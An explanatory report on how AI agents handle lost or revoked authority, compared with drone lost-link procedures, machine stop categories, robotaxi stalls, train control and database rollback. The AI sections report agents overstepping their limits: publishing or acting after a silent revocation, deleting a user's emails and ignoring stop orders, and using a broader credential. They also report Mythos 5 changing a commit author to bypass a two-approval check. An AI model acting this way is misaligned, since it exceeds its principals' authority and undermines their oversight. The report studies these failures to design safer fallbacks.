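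The most realistic test was a software release. In OpenHands, an open-source program for coding agents, each model fixed two historical bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library. It edited the code, ran tests and published the result. The release instructions included a command for checking the approval's status. Under those instructions, an agent that lost permission to publish to production was to publish to staging (a trial copy of the live system) under a separate approval. Each model attempted each bug twice under each of four conditions.

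GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet made 12 runs between them in each condition, and the results were almost uniform. With a valid approval, the agents published to production in all 12 runs. After a visible revocation, they took the permitted route in all 12 and published to staging. When the revocation was silent and the release service checked authority, no agent used the status command before first trying to publish. After the service refused, the agents published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one. When the revocation was silent and the service did not check authority, they published to production without permission in all 12 runs.

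This is encouraging evidence about recovery, although the instructions had already named the fallback. Qwen and Gemma published anything in only two of their 32 runs, mostly because they made errors or ran out of steps, so their failure to publish after a revocation does not show that they recognized it.

### Full marks for unauthorized work

Developers may miss these failures if their tests measure only the outcome. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from τ-bench, an established benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated shop customer, and added an approval that the owner could revoke. The tasks were to change an address, process a return and cancel an order. The owner silently revoked the approval just before the agent's first change.

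Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet each completed all three tasks without authority, but they made no unauthorized changes when they received a visible notice of revocation. The official scorer gave every unauthorized completion full credit because it checks only whether the final database matches the expected one. Similarly, in the software-release test, the code that agents published without permission passed all its tests. Santos-Grueiro recommends reporting authorization separately from task success.

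### How often agents exceed their authority

A much larger study scores authorization in this way, though it is mainly about scope, not withdrawal. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill found that agents acted outside their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had done more than its principal asked. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria and a list of specific actions that the principal did not authorize. In one task, the agent may read a programming forum to diagnose an error but may not post there from the principal's account.

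The agent could always complete the task legitimately, and no access control blocked the forbidden actions. An AI judge read the record of each run and counted the run if it contained at least one listed forbidden action. A human reviewer agreed with the judge's verdict in 97 of 100 sampled runs. Across four models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, the share of runs with a forbidden action ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. Even among runs that completed the task, 19.1% contained a forbidden action. Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

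In most of the tasks behind the 19.2% figure, the principal's authority stayed the same throughout and the agent went beyond it, so the figure is not a rate of continuing after a lapse. Two of the 14 kinds of pressure in the tasks do resemble a lapse. In one, an expired instruction from an earlier conversation still appears to apply, although the agent could find evidence that circumstances have changed. In the other, a large amount of material pushes an early detail about the task's limits out of view. The figure combines these with pressures such as vague wording and malicious messages. It is also not an estimate for everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped. Runs lasted about five minutes at most, too short for most tokens to expire.

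In the study, agents that consulted the principal before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Zhang and colleagues do not treat this difference as proof that asking caused the lower rate. The simulated principal always replied and always refused unauthorized proposals, which a principal on a plane cannot do. In 214 of the 313 runs with both a question and an unauthorized action, the agent asked only after it had already taken an unauthorized action.

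Other evidence suggests that knowing a rule often does not stop agents from breaking it. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that arranged care for patients and could read a guide explaining when they needed consent. Agents broke a permission rule in 29% of the runs in which they read the guide and 39% of the runs in which they did not. Some scheduled care without the patient's permission. The comparison is observational, so reading the guide may not explain the whole difference. Still, a large share of the violations came from agents that had read the relevant rule, and better notices alone would not prevent those violations.

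### Instructions that disappear

An agent can also lose track of limits on its authority during a long task. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so many agent programs periodically replace the older part of a conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out a limit on the agent's authority, the agent continues as if that limit didn't exist.

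Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, reports that this worked for weeks on a test inbox, but that in February 2026 the agent lost the instruction in her real inbox and started deleting emails. Yue said, in a post that Willison (2026) reposted, that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction.

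The agent also continued after she told it to stop. Her screenshots show it running commands while she asked at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, and told it to stop at 6:02 and 6:03. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. One command in the screenshots targeted everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of emails to keep.

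The incident involves two separate failures. The agent first failed to notice that it lacked permission. Yue had never authorized any deletions, but after compaction the agent apparently no longer had the text that said so. Yue then revoked its authority in later messages, and it is unclear whether the model read them and carried on or the program held them back while the commands ran, as the stop faults that Khan measured would allow. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that when Yue asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. This reply is weak evidence of deliberate disregard, because a model's account of its own earlier behavior can be wrong, and by then her question had reminded it of the instruction.

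OpenAI has reported a related failure in one of its own agents. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, quotes an entry dated October 17, 2026 from the company's index of misalignment reports. After a reset wiped the agent's context mid-task, the agent took up an unrelated, malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorized recipient to an outgoing message, but never ran them. Zava recommends treating any reset or compaction as the start of a new session, so that the program reloads the task and its permitted scope before the agent can use a tool again. This measure would have addressed only the first of Yue's two failures.

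### Failed credentials

Developers' reports also describe agents whose credentials stopped working, and some of these agents handled it well. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes examples from Anthropic's internal use of its Claude Mythos 5 model. While translating a set of test questions, the model found that a key no longer worked, investigated why and walked the user through a solution. In another session, it refreshed an authentication token and continued the experiment it had been asked to run. In both cases, a credential had failed but the user still wanted the work done, so renewing access was the right response.

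Other agents have worked around the failure. According to a startup founder's account, retold by the security company Aembit, a coding agent hit a credential error during a routine task, used a different credential with much broader permissions, and caused a serious failure in the live system.

Agents can also try to work around missing approvals. In one of Anthropic's sessions, Mythos 5 was merging code that needed two human approvals because an agent had written it. The model changed the recorded author to the user, which would have reduced the requirement to one approval, and it stated this purpose in its reasoning. A permission check then blocked the change. Anthropic's review of 886 sessions found nine (about 1%) in which the model bypassed a safety restriction instead of considering why it was there.

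Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its internal activity at the time indicates awareness that these actions are transgressive. Anthropic examined this activity as well as the model's written reasoning, which may not reveal such awareness. These findings are the most direct evidence that some agents notice a limit and continue, although they concern reckless actions in general, not lapses in authorization.

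Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to take such actions, and it failed in new ways that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests based on what it had learned.

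Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, argues that an agent in this position may still be pursuing a legitimate goal, but its workarounds exceed the authority it received for the original task. She proposes that the surrounding system reauthorize the agent whenever the task changes materially, so that the agent's drive to finish does not determine what it may do. A failed credential would be a natural point for this check, because the agent could next do anything from renewing the credential in the ordinary way to taking an action nobody has approved.

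## What do drones do when they lose their control link?

A drone that loses contact with its pilot follows instructions that its operator programmed before takeoff. Pilots call the event lost link and the instructions a lost-link procedure. Most of the agents in Santos-Grueiro's tests had only a rule against acting without approval, and had to work out the rest for themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added instructions for handling lost-link drones to its air traffic controllers' manual in a notice titled *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016).

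The control link consists of an uplink, which carries the pilot's commands to the aircraft, and a downlink, which sends back the aircraft's position and condition. The FAA counts the loss of either as lost link. A pilot who loses only the uplink can still watch the aircraft but not steer it, while one who loses only the downlink may still be able to send commands but cannot see whether the aircraft is responding.

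### From the first dropout to the end of the flight

A brief loss of the link does little harm, so the aircraft may wait before it changes course. *UAS Contingency Management*, a NASA simulation study by Fern, Rorie and Shively, modeled several procedures that drone operators were using at the time. In two of them, the aircraft turned around and flew home along the same route, one minute after losing the link in one procedure and eight minutes after in the other.

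A longer wait avoids turning back for a passing fault, but it uses fuel that the return will need. Suppose the aircraft is at distance d from its base when the link fails, and keeps flying directly away at speed v for a time t before it turns. The distance it still has to fly is

D = d + 2vt

The drone in the NASA study cruises at 110 knots, so a one-minute wait adds 3.7 nautical miles to the flight and an eight-minute wait adds 29.3. Circling in place would add only half as much, because the aircraft gets no further from home.

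The aircraft also has to signal that it has lost its link. It does this through its transponder, a radio that answers air traffic radar with a four-digit code. The FAA reserved the code 7400 for lost link, and the transponder can still send it after the link fails because it doesn't depend on that link. Some aircraft could not send 7400 when the FAA introduced it. The Global Hawk, a large military drone, continued to send 7600, the code for an ordinary radio failure, and controllers had to treat the two codes alike.

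Next, the aircraft flies its planned route and may circle at a chosen point while the crew tries to reconnect. Fern and colleagues explain that most procedures bring the aircraft back to base, where the crew can regain control through a direct, line-of-sight radio link. The return is therefore an attempt to restore contact as well as to land.

If nobody can restore the link, the FAA's notice requires flight termination, which means deliberately ending the flight. A drone in the air, unlike many machines on the ground, can't simply switch itself off, so the operator has to choose beforehand where this will happen. According to the notice, a lost-link procedure should specify at least:

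- the route the aircraft will fly
- the points where it will circle
- its altitudes
- the procedures for communication
- the points where it will end the flight if recovery is not feasible

When a controller sees code 7400, they look up the procedure in the documents that authorize the flight, coordinate with others so that the drone can carry it out, and tell a supervisor so that someone records the event. The FAA wanted controllers to have the procedure at their position in its simplest form.

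### Why controllers need to know the plan

Controllers normally keep aircraft apart by telling pilots to turn, climb or slow down. The pilot of a drone that has lost its link may still be able to talk to the controller, but cannot carry out those instructions. The controller has to move the other aircraft instead, which requires knowing where the drone will go.

Air traffic controllers often had trouble finding out what a drone would do if it lost its control link. The FAA study *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2019) explains that the certificates authorizing drone flights had no standard format, so a controller might not find the procedure when it was needed. In earlier FAA sessions, controllers had cared more about knowing which procedure the drone would follow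 than about what the procedure was. They also wanted only a few standard procedures, so they would have less to look up.

To test a remedy, Thompson and colleagues added each drone's lost-link route as a note to the published routes and approaches that controllers already use for ordinary aircraft. Ten working controllers, none of whom had handled drones before, then managed simulated traffic around Oakland, California. They worked in pairs, with arrivals and departures as separate sectors. Of the 15 half-hour scenarios, 12 included at least one lost link. Afterwards the controllers ranked the situations by difficulty.

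| What the drone did after losing its link | Mean rank (1 = easiest) |
|---|---|
| No lost link, for comparison | 1.0 |
| Continued its planned arrival | 2.8 |
| Turned back after takeoff without circling | 3.5 |
| Turned back after takeoff, circling once first | 3.9 |
| Diverted to another airport | 5.2 |
| Two drones lost their links at overlapping times | 5.4 |
| Landed against the flow of other traffic | 6.2 |

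A drone that continued its planned arrival made so little difference that the controllers handling departures did not consider it a lost link. The worst-ranked drone was also doing what its operator had programmed. The operator had chosen its arrival route to suit the forecast wind. After the link failed, the wind shifted and the airport reversed its direction of traffic, but nobody could change the drone's route, so it flew in against the flow.

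Controllers appear to have held other aircraft on the ground to let the drone land. Takeoffs fell to about 20 per scenario, compared with 26 or 27 in the other arrival scenarios. The difference was statistically significant relative to the other lost-link scenarios, but not relative to the comparison runs without a lost link. Controllers rated the situation 7.1 out of 10 for safety, compared with 9.0 when the drone arrived in the same direction as the other aircraft. A fallback that works as designed can therefore still do harm if circumstances have changed since it was written.

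The evidence on circling was mixed. Aircraft came closer together than the rules allow eight times when a drone turned back after takeoff without circling, and five times when it circled once to give controllers more time. Yet controllers ranked the procedure with circling as slightly harder. There were too few of these events for a statistical test, and Thompson and colleagues saw no consistent advantage either way. They suggested that airports might choose different procedures, but each should keep to its own. All ten controllers thought the published routes were a workable way to tell them what a drone would do.

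Fern and colleagues found smaller effects in the NASA study. They recruited 12 retired controllers and had them manage a busy simulated sector feeding Los Angeles International Airport, with one drone among the ordinary aircraft. Nothing went wrong in two of the ten runs. In the others, the drone returned to base after one or eight minutes, kept to its programmed course, or made an emergency landing after a drop in oil pressure. The researchers expected sudden turns and large changes of altitude to make the controllers' work harder and less safe.

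The measurements did not support this. Aircraft came too close together 0.6 times per run on average, with no significant difference between the procedures. The emergency landing, which involved the steepest descent, had the lowest rate. Other aircraft took about the same time to cross the sector whatever the drone did. But the controllers ranked the four procedures in the same order for safety, efficiency and workload. They preferred the drone that kept to its course, followed by the one that turned back after eight minutes, the one that turned back after one minute, and the emergency landing.

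The NASA results do not show that any procedure would be acceptable. The participants had about 25 years' experience each, and all of them had worked at the real facility, one of the busiest in the country. The FAA had already agreed to most of the procedures in the test, partly because they caused little disruption. Every run also included a drone, so the study could not measure how a drone's presence alone affects a controller's work.

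The controllers' preferences are more consistent than the safety data. In both studies, controllers found it easiest when the drone continued along the route they already expected. In terms of the three cases at the start, this is closest to finishing the task, which would usually be the worst choice for a payments agent without authority. Continuing suits the drone because the operator had permission for that route, the people nearby knew about it, and it ended on a runway.

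### When the procedure does not run

On August 2, 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a 3,150-pound unmanned helicopter, from its air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. The ground crew lost contact about 75 minutes after takeoff, according to FlightGlobal. The helicopter's program should have brought it straight back to base, but it veered northwest. It flew 23 miles, into restricted airspace near the capital, according to a Navy captain's statement in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). It was still about 40 miles from Washington, a Navy spokesman told CBS News, and the FAA knew whose aircraft it was and was monitoring it.

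The crew regained control by switching to another ground control station. CBS News reported that they reprogrammed the helicopter and brought it back about 20 minutes after losing contact. The Navy blamed a software anomaly and restricted further Fire Scout flights. According to The Register, a user's action had combined with the software error. In AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, another Navy spokesman confirms that the automatic return did not work as planned.

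Lost-link software is hard to trust because it takes over only when the link has failed. A fault in it can go unnoticed through hundreds of normal flights, then appear when the pilot is least able to correct it. After the Fire Scout's automatic return failed, the crew saved the flight because they had a second way to reach the aircraft.

In 2017, a US Army Shadow, a fixed-wing drone, lost contact in Arizona and came down about 630 miles away in Colorado, instead of returning to its base or ending its flight near it.

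Fern and colleagues mention a third loss, of a classified RQ-170 stealth drone in the Middle East in 2011, as another case in which an aircraft did not follow its procedure as the crew expected. They also cite incident reports from civil airspace in which drones left their assigned altitudes or changed heading unexpectedly after losing their links. These cases don't give a failure rate, since a drone that returns home as planned rarely makes the news, but they show why the FAA planned for the procedure to fail. Under its notice, controllers follow the emergency chapter of their manual when they see a drone stray from its programmed procedure.

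### The proposed US rule for longer flights

Many of the procedures above are for large aircraft that fly under individual approvals. The FAA has proposed a general rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS) at or below 400 feet, for example to deliver packages or survey land. These drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including their load. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* summarizes the main provisions.

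Operators would need FAA approval for the area where they intend to fly. They would have to ensure adequate communications coverage there and have procedures for losing communications with the drone. They would also have to report any loss of control or communication, any unplanned landing, and any malfunction that takes a drone into an unauthorized area. These reports could eventually provide the failure rate that news coverage cannot. A flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft and step in if safety required it, but could only step in while some means of control remained.

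The coverage requirement is loose. Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, a commentary from the drone trade press, objects that "adequate" has no technical threshold and suggests, as an example, that the link should work more than 99% of the time. Even this would leave room for disagreement. On a one-hour flight it would allow almost 36 seconds without a link, which could be many brief gaps that no one notices or a single gap long enough to trigger some drones' fallbacks. The vagueness may be partly deliberate, because the US Department of Transportation's *Notice of proposed rulemaking (NPRM)* describes the proposed regulations as performance-based, meaning that they set the result an operator must achieve and leave the method open.

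Part 108 is not yet in force. The FAA published its proposal on August 7, 2025, and Congress gave it 16 months from then, until December 7, 2026, to issue a final rule. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on December 3 that the rule had been under review since July 10 at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that checks new regulations. In January, the FAA had reopened public comments on which aircraft must give way and how they make themselves visible to each other electronically. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

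### How far the comparison with software agents goes

Much of a lost-link procedure could carry over to software. A principal could authorize a short fallback before the task starts. If the payments agent lost contact, for example, it might stop paying, check on payment 60 and hand over its list. Developers could test the fallback by cutting the agent's connection during a trial run, which might expose a fault like the Fire Scout's before it matters. The agent could also send a signal like code 7400 to the services it works with, so their operators would know what it would do next.

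The comparison between drones and AI agents is weakest on permission, because losing the link cuts off contact without revoking the drone's permission to fly. If the owner of the drone that kept to its programmed course in the NASA study had cancelled the mission after the link failed, the drone would have flown it anyway. On a survey flight this might waste an afternoon's fuel, but a payments agent that did the same would pay 40 suppliers with money the finance director had decided to keep. Lost-link procedures are a good model for an agent that has lost contact, but they are much less useful for one that has received a clear order to stop, since a drone with a lost link can't receive that order.

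A drone can also land without anyone's cooperation because its autopilot controls the motors directly. A software agent usually needs a working credential to carry out its fallback, so it needs a permission that outlasts its main authority. One example is a wind-down grant, which is narrow authority given in advance to bring a task to a safe state.

Some software tasks may have no safe stopping point equivalent to landing a drone. A drone on the ground needs no further decisions for a while, and an agent can often reach a similar state by taking a half-installed server out of use. But suppose an agent is moving customer records from an old database to a new one while new orders arrive in both. Neither database is complete, and they become harder to reconcile the longer the agent waits. The developers would have to create a safe stopping point before the work began, for example by moving one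 group of customers at a time.

Air traffic controllers also clear a path for a drone that has lost its link, whereas a purchasing department will keep editing supplier records after a payments agent stops communicating. A software fallback is therefore at least as likely to be out of date when it runs as the arrival route at Oakland, which was wrong for the wind. Fuel also limits how long a drone can misbehave, as it must have done for the Shadow. A job that emails suppliers every Monday has no such limit, so someone has to give it an end date.

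An attacker can also trigger the lost-link procedure deliberately by jamming the control link with radio noise, without breaking into the aircraft. According to the FAA, the proposed Part 108 would require manufacturers to protect drones from intentional electronic interference. Such protection can make jamming harder but probably not impossible. A predictable route also has a drawback here, because an attacker may know it in advance, as controllers do.

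A principal choosing a fallback should consider who would benefit from triggering it, because an attacker who cannot steal an agent's credentials may still be able to block its heartbeats. If a payments agent's fallback were to send the remaining payments, a fraudulent supplier near the end of the list would have a reason to cut the connection before anyone noticed the false invoice. A fallback that restores old software on 100 servers could be just as useful to an attacker if the new version fixed a security flaw. If the payments agent held the remaining payments instead, an attacker could only delay them, though the delay could be long if the attacker kept blocking the heartbeats.

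## When is it dangerous for a machine to stop where it is?

Unlike a drone in flight, most machines on the ground can stop where they are, but whether this is safe depends on the place. A car with its engine off and its brakes on can stay at the kerb for days, but on a railway crossing it is safe only until the next train. An engineer therefore can't identify a safe state by looking at the machine alone.

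A fail-safe system responds to a fault by moving to a harmless state, usually by stopping. Many trains, for example, use air pressure to hold their brakes off, so a burst hose applies the brakes. A fail-operational system keeps doing its essential job despite the fault, usually by using backup parts. Designers need a fail-operational system where stopping would be dangerous, as in an airliner that loses one of its flight computers.

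Some machines need both designs at different times. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the "safe mode" that most probes from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory have. It ends the current sequence of commands, turns off nonessential equipment, and gives engineers time to find the fault. During a critical event, however, the craft has to complete the event on time, and its own safety has lower priority until then. If a probe shut down during the engine burn that should put it into orbit, it would fly past the planet. Similarly, an agent installing software on 100 servers can usually stop between servers, but halfway through an installation it needs a way to finish or reverse it.

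### Cutting the power or braking first

The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Safety of machinery* (2016), the standard IEC 60204-1, defines the three ways of stopping a machine that factory engineers choose between. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on.

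The same robot may offer more than one stop category. According to *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, a category 0 stop removes power from the drive units at once. In a category 1 stop, the robot brakes with its own motors and loses power after about a second. In a category 2 stop, according to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, the arm stays on its planned path as it stops and keeps its power afterwards. A worker could use this kind of stop to pause an arm holding a part, then let it continue from the same position.

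Cutting the power does not always stop a machine quickly. Schneider Electric warns users to keep people away while a machine coasts to a halt, because the motor cannot brake moving parts without power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so a fault could set the machine moving again. wenglor's *Stop Category* therefore permits categories 0 and 1, but not category 2, for a shutdown when there is danger.

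Revoking all of a software agent's credentials at once resembles a category 0 stop. It prevents new actions but may leave server 41 half-installed. A category 1 stop would let the agent keep one narrow credential only long enough to finish or restore that server. Pausing the agent with all its credentials intact resembles a category 2 stop. This is convenient when a manager wants to check an invoice, but inadequate when someone suspects that an attacker controls the agent. ABB's robot loses power after about a second whether or not it has braked properly, and an agent's credential would need a similar time limit that the agent could not extend.

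### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

An automated car that can't or shouldn't continue its trip is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on the fault and the surroundings, the car might park at the kerb or stop in its lane. The risk is minimal only compared with the car's other options, so it can still be high. The term also leaves out harms other than crashes, such as an ambulance getting stuck behind the car.

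On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait until they get an answer. The staff advise the car on the safest action but do not drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

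Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's utilities regulator that this caused little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed the usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that needed outside help under the regulator's definition. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to be the number of stops, since a car could stop more than once. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as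 congestion, and that some retrieved cars were parked out of the way.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, so the cautious rule worked most of the time. It failed because many cars needed the same staff at once. As a hypothetical example, if the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive, 600 requests will be waiting after half an hour, and a new one will take six minutes to reach the front. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Philip Koopman, a researcher in automated-vehicle safety, explains that stopping and asking for help is a common response to uncertainty but becomes a problem when thousands of vehicles do it.

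SFCTA reports that stopped Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so its cars have more context and send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company described further changes, including more training for its hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it has per car. The changes to the cars mainly reduce the need to ask for help, and would do less for a car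 already waiting in an intersection without an answer.

On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymos in San Francisco stopped for a different reason, heavy traffic after a fireworks display. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that cars without charge blocked traffic. An electric car that waits, like a hovering drone, uses up the energy it needs to move somewhere better.

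The most dangerous of these stoppages happened in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026. Starting at 8:57 p.m., robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service halted across the city. Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered the safety stops. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, *Fortune*, 2026).

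One passenger, Lu, spent nearly two hours in a stopped robotaxi in the middle of a ring road while trucks sped past on both sides. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, he describes the car's emergency call system as useless. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. Police reported no injuries, although Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars.

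Software agents can stop together in the same way. If 100 agents renew their tokens at one authorization server and that server fails, all of them may lose access within the hour, each partway through a different step. The people who clean up after them then face 100 requests at once. A developer who tests a fallback by disconnecting a single agent won't find this problem.

### A train's permission to move

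The European Train Control System (ETCS) makes sure a train has room to stop within the distance it has permission to travel. The control center gives the train a movement authority, which is permission to proceed to a stated point. A glossary by the European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF, 2019) defines the end of this authority as the location to which the train may move and at which its target speed is zero.

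A computer on the train enforces the limit. Several times a second, it calculates how far the train would travel if the emergency brake came on at that moment (European Railway Agency, *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves*, 2020). It uses worst-case values for the error in the measured speed and for any acceleration before the brakes take full effect. If the driver brakes too late, the computer applies the brakes itself.

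With a constant deceleration a, a train moving at speed v needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

to stop. A speed of 300 km/h is 83.3 meters per second. At a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², the distance is 83.3² / 1.4, or about 4,960 meters, and the stop takes almost two minutes. Solving the same equation for speed, v = √(2ad), gives the fastest the train may be moving at each distance from the end of its authority:

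| Distance to the end of the authority | Highest speed at which the train can still stop |
|---|---|
| 5,000 m | 301 km/h |
| 2,500 m | 213 km/h |
| 1,000 m | 135 km/h |
| 100 m | 43 km/h |

Real trains need a larger margin. In the agency's example, a train at 300 km/h on wet rails and a 1% downhill slope needs 7,513 meters to stop, counted from the moment the display first tells the driver to brake. The train covers 1,083 of those meters during the 13 seconds the system allows for the driver to act, and another 208 during the 2.5 seconds the emergency brake needs to build up force. The example also assumes a cautious braking rate, which the brakes should fail to reach on dry rails in only one emergency stop in a billion.

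On a clear line, the driver may never notice the limit, because the control center extends the train's authority as the train ahead moves away. This authority is like a lease measured in distance, and the train must start braking about 5 km before the authority runs out. A payments agent can use almost all of its lease if each payment takes two seconds. But like the train, an agent that needs four minutes to leave a server in working order must start that work at least four minutes before its lease expires.

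The control center can also shorten a train's authority, but the train still needs the same distance to stop. If the center moved the end of the authority to 2 km ahead of a train traveling at 300 km/h, the train would pass the new end at 232 km/h even if it immediately began braking at 0.7 m/s² (√(83.3² − 2 × 0.7 × 2,000) = 64.4 m/s). A signaller therefore can't safely give that track to another train just because the first train's authority has ended. The European Railway Agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, a chapter of the ETCS driver's handbook, notes that some national rules require a train to be at a standstill before anyone changes the existing arrangements.

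When a train loses radio contact, its reaction depends on national settings. The European Railway Agency's *T_NVCONTACT* defines the maximum time the train may go without a safe message from the control center before it reacts. Exceeding this limit does not trigger a reaction in known radio holes, where silence is normal. Elsewhere, the train may make an emergency stop, apply its service brake, or do nothing. If it does nothing, the onboard computer still enforces the end of the last authority it received, which limits the risk.

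If a new message arrives after the service brake comes on, the system can release the brake before the train has stopped. If the train stops without a new authority, the system shortens the old one to the train's current position. The driver reports to the signaller and can't go further without permission.

A train that stops on the open line is much safer than a robotaxi that stops on a ring road, mainly because the trains behind it stop too. Railways divide their lines into blocks that normally hold no more than one train each, according to the European Railway Agency's glossary (2023), and the trains behind are authorized to run only up to the occupied block. In Wuhan, no similar system held back the trucks. A software agent is safer to stop if the systems around it leave its unfinished work alone, for example by sending no customers to server 41.

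### When a spacecraft hears nothing from Earth

A probe near Saturn can't stop and wait for someone to repair it. If its receiver fails, it can't receive a command from Earth to switch to the spare. Many probes therefore carry a command-loss timer, which NASA's *Onboard Systems* describes as a countdown that every command from Earth resets, for example to a week. If the timer reaches zero, the software treats this as a failure of the receiver or a related part and tries to restore contact.

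In April 1978, one of Voyager 2's two receivers failed, as did a capacitor in the other, and engineers had to work out how to send commands to the craft. The timer may also run out because of a broken antenna on Earth or interference with the signal. The software can't repair an antenna on Earth, so it makes sense for it to try every spare on board.

Morgan sets out how Cassini, the probe that orbited Saturn, would respond:

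1. It enters safe mode, points its main antenna at the Sun and waits 15 hours.
2. It switches to spare radio units and tries other antennas and orientations, pausing five to seven hours after each group of commands.
3. It changes to its second main computer and starts again.

The pauses give engineers time to try each new arrangement, since a signal takes well over an hour to arrive. Most of the craft's automatic responses eventually shut themselves off so that a false alarm can't keep them running, but this one repeats until a command gets through.

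The timer and a heartbeat rule both measure silence. A heartbeat rule may end an agent's authority because its controller might be gone, while the timer makes the craft check itself for faults. An agent can do both. After a long silence, the payments agent could stop making payments, as Cassini ends its current sequence, and then test its own network connection and try a second channel to the finance director.

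The comparison has a limit, because Cassini tries only its own radios, in an order its engineers chose in advance. The coding agent in Aembit's account also looked for another way to proceed, but the credential it found had much broader permissions. An agent that has lost contact can safely try to restore it only through the channels and credentials its principal has given it for that purpose.

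## What can be rolled back, and what cannot?

A database can erase unfinished work completely because it controls all the data involved and records the old values. An agent that works across a bank, an airline and an email service doesn't have that control, so it can usually only take new actions that offset the old ones. It may no longer have permission to take them.

### How a database erases unfinished work

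A database transaction is a group of changes that is atomic, meaning that either all the changes take effect or none do. Suppose a bank moves €1,000 from account A to account B. Without atomicity, if the computer crashed after reducing A but before increasing B, the €1,000 would vanish.

To prevent this, the database writes to a log before it changes either account. The log records that A goes from 5,000 to 4,000 and B from 2,000 to 3,000, and finally that the transaction has committed. After a crash, the database completes any missing changes if it finds that final entry, and otherwise restores the old values. Until the transaction ends, locks stop other programs from using the two balances, so nobody can act on a figure that the database later erases.

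If an agent's authority ends partway through a database transaction, the agent has nothing to clean up. When its connection closes or times out, the database restores the old values without needing the agent's credential.

### When two databases must agree

If account B is at another bank, neither bank can erase the other's work. Two-phase commit extends atomicity to this situation. In the first phase, a coordinator asks each participant to prepare. A participant that votes yes has saved everything it needs to either commit or undo its part, and must then follow the coordinator's decision. In the second phase, if every vote was yes, the coordinator tells the participants to commit. Otherwise, it tells them to abort.

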